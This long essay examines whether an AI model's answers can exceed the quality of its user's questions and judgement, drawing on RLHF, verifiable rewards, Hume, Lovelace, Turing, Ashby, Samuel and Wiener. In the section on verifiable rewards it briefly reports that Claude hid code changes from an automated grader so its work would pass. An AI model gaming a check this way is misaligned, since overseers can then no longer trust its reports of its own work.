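# Can an AI system's output be better than its user's questions and judgement?

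## What would it mean for an output to be better than its user?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer requests that people type. Many people who teach or write about these models warn that an answer will be no better than the person asking. Long before chatbots, programmers had a similar saying, "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that a sound program run on bad data returns bad results. The AI version is the ceiling claim, which holds that an output cannot be better than the questions and judgement people supply. If the claim is true, a patient who knows little medicine can get only poor medical advice from a model, and a company that wants better answers should train its staff before paying for a stronger model.

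The usual wordings of the slogan make quite different claims. Shinder, in *The Model Is Only as Clear as You Are*, writes that a model fills the gaps in a request with a guess "only as good as the question you gave it". *Mirrors or Minds* likens the model to a mirror that reflects the asker's level of understanding. The University of Kent's *AI Prompting Tips* makes the milder claim that better input gives better output. It adds that the tools can help whether or not a student understands the subject, though they do worse when the student is unclear. This is hard to reconcile with the mirror comparison. Powrie (2025), in *Garbage in, garbage out*, emphasises the training data and the user's checking that results are fit for purpose, but also credits AI with tackling problems that people find difficult, such as predicting the structure of proteins. So at least some of those who repeat the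 slogan do not hold its strongest form.

Three claims are in play:

- (a) The strict ceiling: no output can be better than the user's own standard.
- (b) The input claim: better questions and better judgement bring better outputs.
- (c) The uptake claim: a user benefits only from what she can recognise and apply.

The input claim and the uptake claim can both hold while the strict ceiling fails. Suppose an examiner who knows the right answer marks out of 100, and a woman working alone would score 40. If she asks a model a vague question, she gets an answer worth 70; if she asks a careful one, she gets an answer worth 85. The input claim holds because the careful question adds 15 points, and the strict ceiling fails because even the vague question gets an answer better than her own. Now suppose she distrusts the most important step in the better answer, leaves it out, and acts on something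 worth 60. Her gain over working alone shrinks from 45 points to 20, as the uptake claim predicts, even though the model's answer was still worth 85.

A defender of the strict ceiling can object that 40 is the wrong number for the user's "own standard", because it measures what she could produce. If the claim is about what she could produce, a pocket calculator is a counterexample, and so, less trivially, is the amateur who solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems with an AI system. Perhaps her standard is what she could recognise as good, which for most people is well above what they could make. Many readers who couldn't write a novel can tell a good one from a bad one. This reading is more plausible, but the model writes its answer before she judges it. Her judgement then determines which answer she keeps and what she does with it, which is the uptake claim again. It could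 limit the answer itself only if it also reached the model through her question or through the model's training.

### The people behind one answer

Suppose a man who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks an AI system whether he can take ibuprofen for his back. Many people contributed to the answer before he asked.

The earliest people to shape a model's output are demonstrators, whose work the model learns to imitate. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. After enough of this, the model continues a text much as the people who write such texts would. What it learns about ibuprofen, for example, comes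 partly from pharmacists and partly from people guessing on forums.

Continuing a text is a different job from answering a question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When they asked GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the time, what a certain list did in a short piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options, like those on a page of exam questions. Their remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, covering some 13,000 prompts, for the system to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the system's own answers to each prompt in a set of about 33,000. A second model, the reward model, learned from those rankings to predict, as a single number, how much the contractors would like an answer. In the last step,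 which needed no labels from contractors, the system answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training program adjusted the system to favour answers that scored highly.

The contractors who did the ranking are raters, people who judge outputs to train or test a model. They are usually not the users, though loose discussion of the ceiling often confuses the two. Ouyang and colleagues warn that their raters did not write most of the prompts and might misread what the user wanted. They asked the raters to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip very unclear requests. A rater given the ibuprofen question would see one sentence and know nothing about the man. She might well prefer a cautious answer that asks about his kidneys, when he would have preferred a plain yes.

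So the raters' judgement shaped the answer, even if the user's own judgement is poor, and an expert user is still subject to the raters' blind spots. In OpenAI's project, the raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were made by only one contractor each because of cost. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. Users sometimes act as raters too. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, lists user data among the training material for its Claude Opus 5.5 model, alongside text generated by other models. But a user's feedback can affect only later models, not the answer he has already received.

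For some tasks a developer can do without raters. A verifiable reward is a training signal that a program computes, with no human opinion of the output. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes how the Chinese company of that name trained a model called R1-Zero this way. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. If the question was mathematical, a program compared the final answer with the known result; if the task was to write code, the program ran the code against prepared tests. (A second reward, for laying the answer out in the required format, can be ignored here.) The training then compared each attempt with its siblings:

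advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more probable and the steps in the wrong ones less probable. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problems. On a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

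DeepSeek chose to train on verifiable rewards because it accepted that a model that copies human reasoning is "inherently capped" by the human examples. The approach spread quickly. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, credited it with most of the progress in capability during 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

People are still involved in this kind of training, since somebody chose the problems and wrote the answer key and the tests. A program can also be a poor judge. Anthropic reports that in some training exercises Claude hid changes to code from the automated grader so that its work would pass. No program can check advice about a sore back the way a compiler checks code. For general requests of that sort, the training of the finished *DeepSeek-R1* went back to using reward models. The preferences behind its reward model for helpfulness, which covered 66,000 pairs of answers,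 came from an earlier DeepSeek model that judged each pair four times. The "rater" is therefore sometimes another model, and people influence the result indirectly, through that model's own training.

The man with the sore back can affect the result when he asks the question, when he chooses among answers, and when he acts. His request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out facts on which the right answer depends. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and taken with some blood-pressure drugs it can harm the kidneys, especially weak ones. He has not mentioned that a doctor once worried about his kidneys. A model cannot supply that fact, but it can ask for it or give an answer that covers both cases. He may also choose among answers by asking again until he gets one he likes. If the answers are worth 50, 70 and 85, he cannot get more than 85 by choosing and may well end up with 50. Finally,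 he may not act on the advice. If he is told to take the tablets for no more than three days but takes them for three months, the advice does little for him.

### When the user's pleasure is the standard

The ibuprofen answer can be better than the man's judgement of it because the drug's effect on his kidneys does not depend on what he thinks. That effect provides an independent standard, which is a test of quality that does not depend on the opinion of the user or the rater. A mathematical proof has one too, since each step either follows or does not, and so does a diagnosis, since the patient either has appendicitis or does not. In such cases the strict ceiling is a claim about the world that evidence can refute.

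An eight-line birthday poem that a woman requests for her sister looks different, because its only purpose is to please. If its quality is just how much it pleases the woman, the strict ceiling can seem true by definition, because no poem could be better than she thinks it is.

That does follow, but it supports the ceiling less than it appears to. On this definition, the poem's quality equals her verdict on it, and she can still judge it far better than any poem she could have written or had in mind when she asked. The definition rules out only a poem that is good although she thinks it poor.

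In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume asks whether that case is really impossible. He first gives the argument for the other side, that an opinion can fail to match a fact, whereas a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, and so "all sentiment is right". He then observes that nobody sticks to this for long. People would find a critic who ranked John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, level with Milton just as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife.

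Hume's best argument is a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, the other that it is good apart from a hint of iron, and the company laughs at both. When they empty the cask, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. The tasters had detected something real that everyone else had missed. Hume thinks that principles drawn from works that have pleased many ages serve the same purpose in the arts as the key, because a good critic can use them to convince a bad one. Without that proof, the critic's taste would still be better, as the tasters' was before anyone found the key, but this would be harder to show. Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges, who have good sense and a delicate taste, and who have practised, made comparisons and shed their prejudices.

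Readers have long complained that this account is circular, because it uses good judges to identify good works and good works to identify good judges. Hume replies that whether a critic has these qualities is a question of fact, open to argument like any other. That works well enough for practice and comparison, since one can find out how much poetry somebody has read, but less well for delicacy. The key in the cask showed that the wine tasters were right, and a poem usually contains nothing comparable to show a sceptic.

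Two of Hume's observations about ordinary people are enough to make the case against the strict ceiling, without the rest of his theory. He observed that a florid style pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome, and that many people with only a dim sense of beauty on their own can enjoy a fine stroke once somebody points it out. Suppose the woman picks the draft with the most rhymes on Monday, but by Saturday she winces at it and the plainer draft has begun to seem better. By her own later judgement, the plainer draft was better on Monday than she thought. An output can therefore exceed the standard a user has today, without any appeal to critics, if her taste changes over time, as nearly everyone's does.

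Hume also allows that some differences of taste are blameless on both sides, and that no standard can settle them. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. If the woman simply likes comic verse and the model writes something tender, the model has failed her, and no true judge can overrule her. Her preference determines what kind of poem counts as good, but the comic poem she gets may still be much funnier than any she could have written.

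Most real requests mix the two kinds of quality. The sister's name and age in the poem are right or wrong regardless of how anyone feels. The man with the sore back wants both reassurance and safety, and an answer can do well on one and badly on the other.

### What a fair test would measure

A test of the ceiling claim needs the user's result without help, the system's result alone, the result of the two together, and a standard independent of all three. The user's unaided result is needed to show whether the system helped, and the system's result alone is needed to show whether the user improved its output or made it worse. The independent standard is the easiest to overlook. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the trained system's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and that a separate group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred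 them at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the answers pleased raters, but another measure is needed to establish whether they were true.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes human augmentation, in which person and machine together beat the person alone, from synergy, in which they beat both the person alone and the machine alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pools 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on newer experiments, all with generative AI, and finds augmentation of about half a standard deviation (0.53). Only 171 of those effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, the pair did worse than the better of the two working separately, by 0.35 of a standard deviation. Augmentation was larger where the AI alone did better than the person alone.

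The first figure counts against the strict ceiling if a user's standard means what she could produce. It doesn't measure what she could recognise. One could test that separately, for instance by showing her pairs of answers of known quality and counting how often she picks the better one. The second figure roughly fits the uptake claim that users fail to use all that the system offers, but it also includes cases in which the person was better than the system and the system made the result worse. Both figures deserve some caution because AI agents did the searching and extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results also vary widely between experiments, and the pool mixes accuracy with speed and creative quality, so some of the underlying measures are much less independent than a proof check.

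The phrase "the system alone" can also mislead, because somebody still has to write the question. In an experiment that is often the researcher, who knows which facts matter and includes them, whereas the man with the sore back does not mention his kidneys. A careful test would therefore run the system twice, once on the researcher's full description of the case and once on the user's own words. The drop in quality from the first answer to the second is due to the user's poorer question, and any further drop, from the answer he received to what he did, is a loss in uptake.

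## Is there a reason in principle why a machine could not outdo the person who directs it?

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow an analysis, but it could not anticipate a mathematical truth. The remark has become the classic source for the ceiling claim, because if a machine only carries out orders, any merit in the result seems to belong to whoever gave them.

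Lovelace did allow the engine an indirect part in discovery, though the new ideas would still come from mathematicians. In the longer passage that Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* quotes, she predicted that mathematicians would rearrange their formulas to suit the machine and see their subjects in a new light as a result.

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave several answers to Lovelace, some much better than others. He noted that her sentence about orders does not contain the word "only". She was describing what she had reason to believe about one machine, the Analytical Engine, and did not have to claim more for it. The Engine was also universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. So if any digital computer can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have too, whatever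 Babbage and Lovelace thought.

This is fair to Lovelace, but it doesn't show that any computer can originate anything. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because he worked out what they would do in a hurried, slipshod way. This is a weak reply, because a machine with a loose wire can surprise people too. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies from the earlier ones, but nobody would call those replies good.

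Turing's better reply explains why people expect no surprises. They assume that as soon as a mind has a fact, it also has all the consequences of that fact. He thought this assumption was useful but false, and that it led people to see no value in merely working out consequences. Chess shows that it is false, because a beginner who has learned the rules knows everything that determines which moves are good but still can't find them.

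Turing also doubted that "ordering" is the right word once a machine learns. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it. He compared an ordinary machine to a piano string, which sounds when struck and then falls silent, and asked whether a machine could be like an atomic pile above the critical size, in which one incoming neutron sets off more and more. He admitted that such comparisons prove nothing, but they show that a defender of machine originality has to explain how a small input from a person could lead to a much larger result that is also good.

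### The stoker and the telephone directory

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, was one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) set out to show that people of average intelligence could build a machine to solve problems beyond any human being. He began by treating the solution of a problem as a selection from possibilities. Producing the possibilities is easy. A doodling child might write cos²x + sin²x = 1, which is one of 50¹³, or about 2⁷³, possible strings of 13 symbols if each symbol can be any of 50. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of colliding molecules are read as a code, a cubic centimetre of air spells out the equation more than 100,000 times a second. The child is not a mathematician, because he will just as readily write that the sum is 2. As he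 learns mathematics, he writes fewer formulas, and a larger share of them are true.

Perhaps, then, a random source could generate the possibilities and a device could pick out the answer. Ashby imagined a critic who objects that such a device "can select only what he has made it to select", and so can do no more than its designer. He called this clearly plausible and answered it with a comparison. A medieval engineer who knew about levers and pulleys could have argued that no machine can amplify a man's power, because no machine gives out more work than a man puts in. Yet a single stoker keeps a whole factory turning by shovelling coal into a furnace. Energy is still conserved, because burning the coal releases the energy stored in it, which is far more than the stoker uses to lift it. The engineer had overlooked the possibility that a man's small effort could control a supply of energy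 that did not come from him.

Selection can also work in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve then separates the stones from the soil. Ashby measured the selection at each stage in bits to show that the second can be larger than the first. A choice between two equally likely options takes one bit, and picking one item from N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits, roughly the number of times one must halve the list to reach a single item.

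Ashby needs a plumber and knows of only two, Brown and Green. He chooses Green:

log₂ 2 = 1 bit

His secretary then looks for Green's number in a directory of 50,000. Since 2¹⁵ is 32,768 and 2¹⁶ is 65,536, the answer must lie between 15 and 16 bits:

log₂ 50,000 = log₁₀ 50,000 ÷ log₁₀ 2 ≈ 4.699 ÷ 0.301 ≈ 15.6 bits

Ashby supplied one bit, which led to a selection of 15.6 bits. This is selection amplification, in which a small human choice leads to a much larger one, normally made by a machine.

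The arithmetic is right, but the critic has a good answer to this example. Ashby already knew the names of two plumbers among the 50,000 subscribers, and narrowing 50,000 down to two takes log₂ 25,000, or 14.6 bits. Choosing between the two takes one more bit, for a total of 15.6, exactly what the secretary used. Given the name "Green", she had everything she needed to find the right line in the book. She supplied the phone number, which Ashby did not have, but he had already chosen the plumber. The same goes for many requests to a computer, such as opening a file by its name.

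Ashby's example would be better if he had said "Find me a plumber who can come tonight". He would then have given a condition without knowing who met it, and the secretary would have found out by ringing round. Ashby's main case is of this kind. He imagined asking a machine for a way of organising society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and no family on less than £500 a year. A person can write down these conditions in a minute without knowing how to meet them.

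He explained how a machine made of two connected systems might search for something that meets such conditions. The first system is the world, or a model of it. The second is a selector, which keeps disturbing the first until it meets the conditions, and only then comes to rest. The two together can therefore settle only in a state that meets the conditions. The designer chooses the conditions and builds the selector, which then rejects one state after another without his involvement.

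Ashby had built a small machine on this principle, the Homeostat. It had four needles and four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another. A bystander could set the connections any way he liked. If the needles did not settle at the centre, the selector kept switching to new combinations until they did. The roughly 300,000 combinations came from a table of random numbers, and nobody had worked out in advance which would steady the needles. A critic could still say that the designer had supplied the table. Ashby replied that a noisy vacuum tube could replace the table, and then the designer would have supplied only the test.

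This refutes the critic's argument as it stands, because a designer can make a device select whatever passes a test without knowing what will pass. But it doesn't show that the device will find anything. Ashby proved that if the process settles, it settles on a solution, but this might take longer than the age of the universe. In a bad case he worked out himself, an answer has 1,000 parts with 100 options for each. That gives 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and testing one a second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years. Testing a million every microsecond would hardly help. But if each part can be tested separately, the search needs only 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one a second. So a great deal depends on whether the problem can be divided into parts and whether there is a test for each part. Ashby had reasons to hope that social and economic problems can often be divided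 this way, but he had not shown it.

### Ashby's chess machine

Ashby had argued for the same conclusion about chess four years earlier, in an article called *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* and at a conference on cybernetics in March 1952. He ruled out one easy way to win. A machine might beat its designer just by calculating further ahead, so he supposed that if the designer could see only three moves ahead, the machine could see no further. The machine would have to win by judging positions better than the designer could have taught it to. His design had three steps:

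1. A random source varies the way the machine plays.
2. The machine puts a value on the positions it can reach, using its current criteria, and chooses its move accordingly.
3. Wins and losses correct the machine. It keeps what it was doing when it won and changes what it was doing when it lost.

Ashby claimed that the designer's rules of good play would limit such a machine. Suppose the designer believes that a queen is worth five pawns, the usual value of a rook, when most players put it at about nine. If he fixes that number in the machine, it will keep trading its queen for a rook and losing. If the number can vary, versions that value the queen more highly will win more games, and the number will rise to a value the designer would have thought absurd. DeepSeek gave much the same reason for training R1-Zero without human solutions to copy.

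The claim is right about rules the machine cannot change, but Ashby came to accept that it is wrong about rules that serve as a starting point. In his 1956 paper he listed knowledge from past problems among the things that shorten a search. In one example, a searcher who picks squares at random on a board needs about 3.6 tries to find a solution, while one who knows how the solutions cluster needs about 2.4.

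At the conference Julian Bigelow, an American engineer who had worked on early computers, objected that a random source adds no information. If a coin toss decides whether the machine advances a pawn, the result has nothing to do with whether advancing it is a good move. Bigelow was right about this, and Ashby himself later stated the general principle in *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961), that both brains and computers can select better than chance only "as a consequence of information received and processed".

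In the chess machine, this information comes from wins and losses. Random variation gives the machine different ways of playing, and the results determine which ones it keeps. Turing had already pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. Suppose the machine has ten criteria and doesn't know whether each one is good or bad for it. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns. A game that ends in a win or a loss gives at most one bit, so the machine needs at least ten games to find the right pattern, and in practice many more, because a machine with good criteria will sometimes lose. But none of these bits has to come from the designer. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, the introduction to a later reprint of Ashby's papers, credits the design jointly to the machine's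 builder and the environment that sent the machine information.

One of Turing's puzzles shows that the machine does not need randomness. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Someone who starts at 51 and works upwards reaches 81 on the thirty-first try, and (8 + 1)² = 81. Someone who picks numbers at random and forgets which ones he has tried will need nearly 150 tries on average, because 81 is the only answer. Turing preferred random search for problems that have many solutions and long stretches with none. So Bigelow was right that the improvement does not come from randomness, but Ashby's conclusion still holds, because the machine could work through the possibilities in order and improve by keeping what wins.

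Bigelow also objected that one cannot separate analysis from strategy. Ashby had set aside machines that win by calculating further and considered only those that win by better judgement. But a judgement such as "a castled king is usually safe" summarises many lines of play that people have already worked through, so a machine with better criteria is in effect calculating further ahead. Bigelow seems to have been right about this too. If so, Ashby's "deeper strategy" is less special than he thought. But a designer whose machine beats him by analysis has still lost, so it doesn't matter to the ceiling claim whether the machine is better at analysis or strategy.

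### Samuel loses to his own program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built something close to Ashby's machine for the simpler game of checkers (draughts). In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program in only 8 to 10 hours of machine playing time.

Samuel tried two methods of learning. In rote learning, the program saved the positions it met and the scores it calculated for them. When a later calculation ended at a saved position, the program could use the old score, which in effect let it look further ahead. This illustrates Bigelow's point, because the program was using its earlier analysis as judgement. With about 53,000 positions saved, it played the opening and the end of the game well but the middle badly, and Samuel rated it a "better-than-average novice".

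In the other method the program scored a position by adding up a number of features:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures something about the position, such as how many more pieces one side has or how freely its pieces can move, and each w sets how much that feature counts. Samuel supplied the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features that he described as redundant and incomplete. He did not specify the weights, or even whether each should be positive or negative. The program adjusted the weights as it played, sometimes against itself, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*.

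Samuel chose the features, so his judgement limited how well the program could play. If the list lacked something important in checkers, and no combination of the other features could stand in for it, no choice of weights could make up for the omission. But this limit was well above Samuel's own level of play. He knew roughly which features mattered but not how much weight each should have, and the program calculated the weights.

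The program's victory over its programmer refutes the critic's claim that no device can do more than its designer, because one clear exception is enough. But it was a modest victory. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played by mail against a later version. Similar results at the level of the best players came only with programs such as AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go with no human games to copy.

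In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used the checkers programs to argue against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what somebody has put in. Machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", he wrote, and this could make them dangerous as well as effective. He granted that people might in principle be able to understand every part of what a machine does, but they might be far too slow, like a driver who understands why he ought to brake but still hits the wall.

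Samuel, whose own program had beaten him, disagreed with Wiener in a reply in *Science* that September. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from occasional malfunctions. Any intentions a machine seems to have, he wrote, are those of its programmer, or follow from them by rules that the programmer specified. In comments dated 1981, he still disagreed, calling Wiener's later worries about automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified.

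The two men used "put in" in different senses. Samuel had put in the aim of winning and a procedure for adjusting the weights, and everything the program did followed from these and from the games it played. In that sense he was right, and he was also right that the program had no purposes of its own. But he had not put in the weights that beat him, because he did not know them. The ceiling claim depends on this second sense, in which a person puts in only what she knows. If "put in" also covers whatever follows from her instructions, the answer can be far better than anything she knows, even if "nothing comes out which has not been put in".

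Control is a separate matter from skill. A February 1950 passage in Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) observed that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program, and that the designer, if sufficiently annoyed, could easily weaken its play. Wiener was more worried, partly because of the machine's speed and partly because the designer may have asked for the wrong thing. If someone trains a machine on war games whose rules for winning do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival. The same danger applies to Ashby's social machine, since a society could meet all three of his conditions and still be a miserable place to live. The person who sets the test does not limit how well the machine can pass it, but she decides what counts as passing. If the test is bad, a machine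 much better than she is at passing it may do her more harm than a weak one.

The exchange leaves open how a designer can know that a machine plays better than he does if he can't predict its moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, addressed this question in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. An amateur playing chess against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, can't predict Kasparov's moves. If he always could, he could play as well as Kasparov. But he can predict with great confidence that Kasparov will win. He can't predict a random player's moves either, but he can be just as confident that the random player will lose.

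This repairs Turing's argument from surprise. Unpredictable moves are evidence of skill only when they keep leading to a predictable result. It also shows that a person can sensibly direct a system whose individual steps she could not have chosen, provided she has reason to expect a good outcome. Kasparov's long record of games gives her that reason. Someone who asks a new system for a new kind of advice has no such record, and she may be unable to predict either the moves or the result.

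### Two arguments that sound like proofs

Some people defend the ceiling claim with a theorem. The data-processing inequality, from information theory, is about how much one thing can reveal about another. Let X be something unknown and Y some data about it. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X, on average. If a program computes Z from Y alone, then

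I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing data cannot make it more informative about X, even if the program tosses coins, as long as the coins have no connection with X. This is Bigelow's first objection in mathematical form.

The theorem is true and has consequences for users. Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely illnesses, so the doctor begins with two bits of uncertainty. The patient's description supplies one bit by ruling out two of the illnesses, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two. A program that works from this description alone can't add to that bit, so its diagnosis will be right half the time at best, however clever the program is. The same limit applies to what a program can tell about the kidneys of the man who asked about ibuprofen and didn't mention them.

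This is a general ceiling only if users already know everything that their words determine. Suppose a woman types the number 8,051 and asks which two primes multiply to give it (they are 83 and 97). Let Y be the number and X the smaller prime. Y determines X, so I(X;Y) is as large as it can be, and the inequality allows the answer to contain everything there is to know about X. In the information-theoretic sense, she had all the information before she asked, but she still didn't know the answer. The theorem doesn't measure the work of getting from Y to X, which is the work that Turing accused people of overlooking.

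Games show how much can be hidden in this way. The rules of checkers determine the result from any position if both sides play perfectly. A program that plays against itself therefore adds nothing about perfect play that the rules did not already determine, but it works out consequences that nobody had worked out before. Games against a person also add information from outside the rules, about how that person plays. Either way, the program can end up with better judgement than the person who typed in the rules.

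There is also the condition that Z comes from Y alone. A system usually has other sources, which one can call W, and then the theorem says only that

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y,W)

If the patient's description leaves two possible illnesses and a blood test distinguishes between them, the two sources together can give both bits, though neither could alone. For a language model, W includes the text it learned from and anything it can look up or measure. The man with the sore back did not know that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, but the pharmacists who wrote about it did. The inequality still applies to all the sources together, and none of them contains information about the state of his kidneys.

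The other argument is much older. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how he can look for something when he doesn't know what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Applied to AI, the argument is that a person who lacks the answer cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, so she gains nothing if the machine produces a better one than she could.

Plato replied that learning is a kind of recollection, which few people would accept now, but the scene he wrote to illustrate this contains a simpler reply. Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and asks a slave boy for the side of a square with twice the area. The first square has an area of four square feet, so the new one must have eight. The boy suggests doubling the side to four feet, which gives sixteen, and then tries three feet, which gives nine. With heavy prompting from Socrates, he arrives at the diagonal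 of the original square, which gives eight. The boy did not know the answer at first, but he could see that sixteen and nine were wrong because he knew the area had to be eight.

A person can have a test for an answer without having the answer. Turing's puzzle about the digits is one example. The two primes are another, since anyone can check them by multiplying 83 by 97. Ashby's machines also depend on the fact that stating a condition can be easier than finding something that meets it. How much easier varies greatly between problems, and some answers are nearly as hard to check as to find.

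Meno's difficulty is real for somebody who has neither the answer nor a way to test it. The man with the sore back cannot tell which of two confident paragraphs about ibuprofen is safer to follow just by reading them, and a blood test won't help him if he doesn't know to ask for one. The better paragraph is still better, but he may well follow the other one. If he can find out which source has usually been right about drugs, he can go by that record, as Kasparov's opponent does. This tests the source rather than the answer, and he can do it without knowing any pharmacology.

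## How far does the question limit the answer?

Before a user reads an answer, her judgement can affect it only through what she tells the system. If the strict ceiling holds anywhere, it should hold at this stage, because the model works from her words, which may be vague, ignorant or wrong.

The wording of a question is likely to affect the answer, because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text the way similar texts usually continue. Texts on the same subject can differ in level and purpose. On a school worksheet, the question "Why is the sky blue?" is usually followed by a sentence or two about scattered sunlight, while on a physics forum it may be followed by an equation. A model that ignored such differences would predict the next word badly, so training makes it sensitive to them.

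Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a few words can do. Suppose that among texts that ask why the sky is blue, nine address general readers for every one that addresses physicists. The asker then adds the phrase "scattering cross-section", which is 50 times as common in the physicists' texts. The odds in favour of a text for physicists become

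(1 ÷ 9) × 50 ≈ 5.6 to 1

which is a probability of about 85%, up from 10%. A model may not do this sum in any literal sense, but a good predictor has to behave roughly as if it did.

A question's assumptions also affect the answer. When a text includes a question about what year something happened, a year usually follows, even if the event never happened. The question's apparent purpose matters too, which is why GPT-3 answered a question about a piece of code with four multiple-choice options.

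None of this limits the knowledge an answer can contain. A simple explanation of why the sky is blue still contains physics that the asker didn't know. Later training also reduces the influence of the asker's wording, since raters have little reason to prefer misspelt answers, even when the question is misspelt. In 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao observed that new tools such as GPT-4 do very well with vague and even slightly mistaken requests, whereas older software needs carefully formatted input. So the mechanism predicts that an answer will tend to match the question in style, but evidence is needed to tell whether it also matches in quality.

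### The mirror hypothesis

In *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2022) suggested that the question might limit the answer. He wanted to explain why three published interviews with language models had reached very different conclusions. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 absurd questions, such as when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. GPT-3 replied with a date in October 2016, and Hofstadter judged it clueless. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, talked to the company's LaMDA model about its feelings and decided that it was sentient. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, also at Google, tested LaMDA with stories about what people think of one another, and was impressed but more guarded than Lemoine.

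Sejnowski proposed that the apparent intelligence of a large language model may mirror the interviewer's. In Turing's test, a person questions a machine to find out whether it can pass for human. In this "reverse Turing test", the conversation would reveal more about the person than about the machine. A later review, *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023), calls the idea the mirror hypothesis.

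Three interviews are weak evidence that a model mirrors its interviewer's intelligence. They involved two different models, and each interviewer chose his own questions and judged the answers himself, on matters such as sentience for which nobody has an independent standard. Hofstadter's interview even counts against the hypothesis if we take it literally. He is highly intelligent, so a mirror of his intelligence should have looked intelligent. GPT-3 instead reflected the form of his questions. He asked for a date and got one, as a child typing the same questions would have.

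Language models often fail to hide what they know when asked to play someone who knows less, which suggests that they do more than mirror the user's input. Researchers who use models to simulate survey participants call this "hyper-accuracy distortion". For example, a model playing a five-year-old may answer a question about galaxy formation that the child could not. In *Framework-based qualitative analysis of free responses of Large Language Models*, a simulated participant called Robert recited the World Health Organization's exercise guidelines word for word, including the 150 minutes a week. The prompt had changed the speaker without limiting the answer to that person's level of knowledge.

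Prompts can still change a model's manner a great deal. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that three systems could pass for human at least half the time in short conversations, but only "when suitably prompted". The mirror hypothesis seems about right for tone and apparent personality. Testing it as a claim about intelligence requires a comparison that measures both the question and the answer.

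### A correlation of 0.925

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, made a comparison of this kind on a very large scale. They took a million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in November 2025, and had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the user's side and its own. Then they averaged the estimates by place. Across 117 countries the two averages had a correlation of 0.925, where 1 would mean that they lay exactly on a straight line. Across 50 US states it was 0.928. (The 50 apparently include Washington, D.C., since the researchers left out Wyoming because of abusive traffic.)

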